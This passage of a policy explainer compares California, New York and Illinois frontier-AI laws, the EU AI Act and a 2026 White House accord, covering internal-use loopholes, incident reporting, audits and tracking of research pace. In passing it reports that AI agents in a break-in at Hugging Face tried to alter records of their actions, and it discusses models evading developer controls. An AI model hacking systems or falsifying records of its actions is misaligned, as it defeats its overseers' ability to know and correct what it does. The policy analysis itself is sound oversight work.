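|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework must cover internal use | Yes | Yes | Yes, from 2028 |
| Confidential summaries of risks from internal use | Every three months, or on a schedule the company chooses | Every three months, or on a schedule the state accepts | Every three months, or on a schedule the state accepts |
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
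| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Yearly, from 2028 |
| Public report on a model used only internally | Not required | Not required | Not required |

The last row follows from the definition of "deploy". All three laws require a public report when a company deploys a new model, which means making it available to others. If only the company's own staff use the model, the company doesn't have to publish a report on it, no matter how long they use it or how much research it does. The state may receive a confidential summary of the risks, but on a three-month schedule, the summary could arrive after the company has used the model to build a better one.

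The frameworks do cover such models. Before a company uses a frontier model extensively in-house, California's law requires it to explain its risk assessments and safeguards, including those for the risk that the model gets around internal oversight (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). But the law sets no particular standards for these disclosures, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly, so a company can choose to do rather little as long as it discloses what it does.

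Once the framework exists, the developer must follow it, which could make a voluntary promise enforceable. If the framework said that the developer would pause a model after finding a certain danger, continuing anyway would break the law. However, the developer can change the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. This is a realistic possibility, since Anthropic dropped its pledge to hold back unsafe models in February 2026.

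The definition of a critical incident is narrow too. It covers misuse of a model's weights or a loss of control that causes death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and deception by a model that gets around its developer's controls and materially increases the risk of catastrophe. A catastrophe in these laws means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The break-in at Hugging Face apparently injured nobody. The agents did try to alter records of their actions, but it is unclear whether this would meet the definition's deception clause. These laws might therefore not require a report of the best-known serious incident so far.

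New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic brought in $3 million of revenue about every 24 minutes, so the fine alone is a weak deterrent. A public finding that a company had lied about its risks would probably hurt it more.

In New York and Illinois, a large developer also needs a current disclosure statement before it can develop a frontier model in the state. This requirement applies long before a model is released, but New York's statement only identifies the company, its main owners and its contacts, and doesn't cover what the model can do.

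The Illinois audit is the most important addition, as Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* points out. California and New York ask companies to describe how they use outside reviewers. Illinois requires companies to hire an auditor that has no financial interest in them, has access to unredacted material, and is paid regardless of the result. The public gets a redacted copy of the report. But the Illinois General Assembly asks auditors to assess whether a company complied with the law and its own framework, not whether its research was going too fast, so a company with a weak framework could pass.

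The EU's AI Act focuses on models that developers place on the European market. Its preamble exempts a developer's own model if it is used only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. It is debatable whether this exempts a model that helps build the company's next commercial product. The EU's voluntary code of practice goes further by asking signatories to assess severe risks throughout development, including before release.

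The three state laws address catastrophic risk. None requires a company to report how much of its AI research is automated or how quickly that research is speeding up, so a regulator could receive every required document and still not know whether the pace of progress had doubled.

### What the White House accord adds

On September 29, 2026, Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page agreement on "super intelligence". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the agreement as voluntary. Each company commits to internal controls, a team that checks them, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that receives the results.

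The controls apply during both training and deployment, so a company can't avoid them by using a model only internally. They should also ensure that models don't hack into systems in unintended ways. This addresses the July break-in more directly than the state laws' definition of an incident does. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes Mark Zuckerberg saying that the commitments should give people more confidence in the technology.

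How much confidence the audits deserve will depend on what the auditors examine. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that there is no government-appointed auditor or common testing method. The companies will develop standards together, and the reports go to their own boards. Under the accord, a board that receives a worrying report must fix the problem, but nobody outside the company can force it to do so or even learn that it received the report. The accord says it may eventually make sense to turn the steps into law, which would remove that weakness.

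The accord also does little to limit the speed of research. Its test is whether controls work as intended, so a company could double the pace of its research every year and still comply fully, as long as its controls worked at the faster pace.

### Outside evaluators and public tracking

Evaluators who work inside a company could learn much more about the pace of research than auditors who check compliance. They could compare what staff produced with different models, see how much compute went to experiments, and ask why a training run succeeded. METR's assessment of Anthropic, for example, produced the best estimate so far of how much AI has sped up a frontier developer.

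But companies grant this access voluntarily, so an evaluator that expects to need access again may hesitate to publish a harsh conclusion, even without pressure from the company. The company can also redact the evidence that would let others check the conclusion, as Anthropic did. A law could reduce both problems by giving approved evaluators a right of access and applying the Illinois rules on payment and financial interests to them. It could still protect trade secrets by letting a regulator see evidence withheld from the public. Evaluators could not slow a company down themselves, but a regulator with that power would have much better evidence for deciding whether to use it.

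OpenAI proposes that governments require it and its competitors to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement. This would fill the largest gap in the state laws by informing the public about the pace of research itself. It would also help competitors that want to disclose more but fear being the only ones to do so.

If each company could choose its own measures, one might report the hours its agents ran and another the share of work they led, and nobody could compare the two. The efficiency and spending figures that economists have asked for would be more useful, but companies guard them closely. OpenAI itself wants to balance transparency against protecting security and proprietary information.

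It also suggests that the debate about pace should include what companies do with compute that new restrictions free up. A public tracker for Astra alone, for example, would have missed the compute that moved from Astra to other models. If companies had to report where such compute went, a government could at least tell whether a rule had slowed research, moved it to another model or shifted resources to safety.
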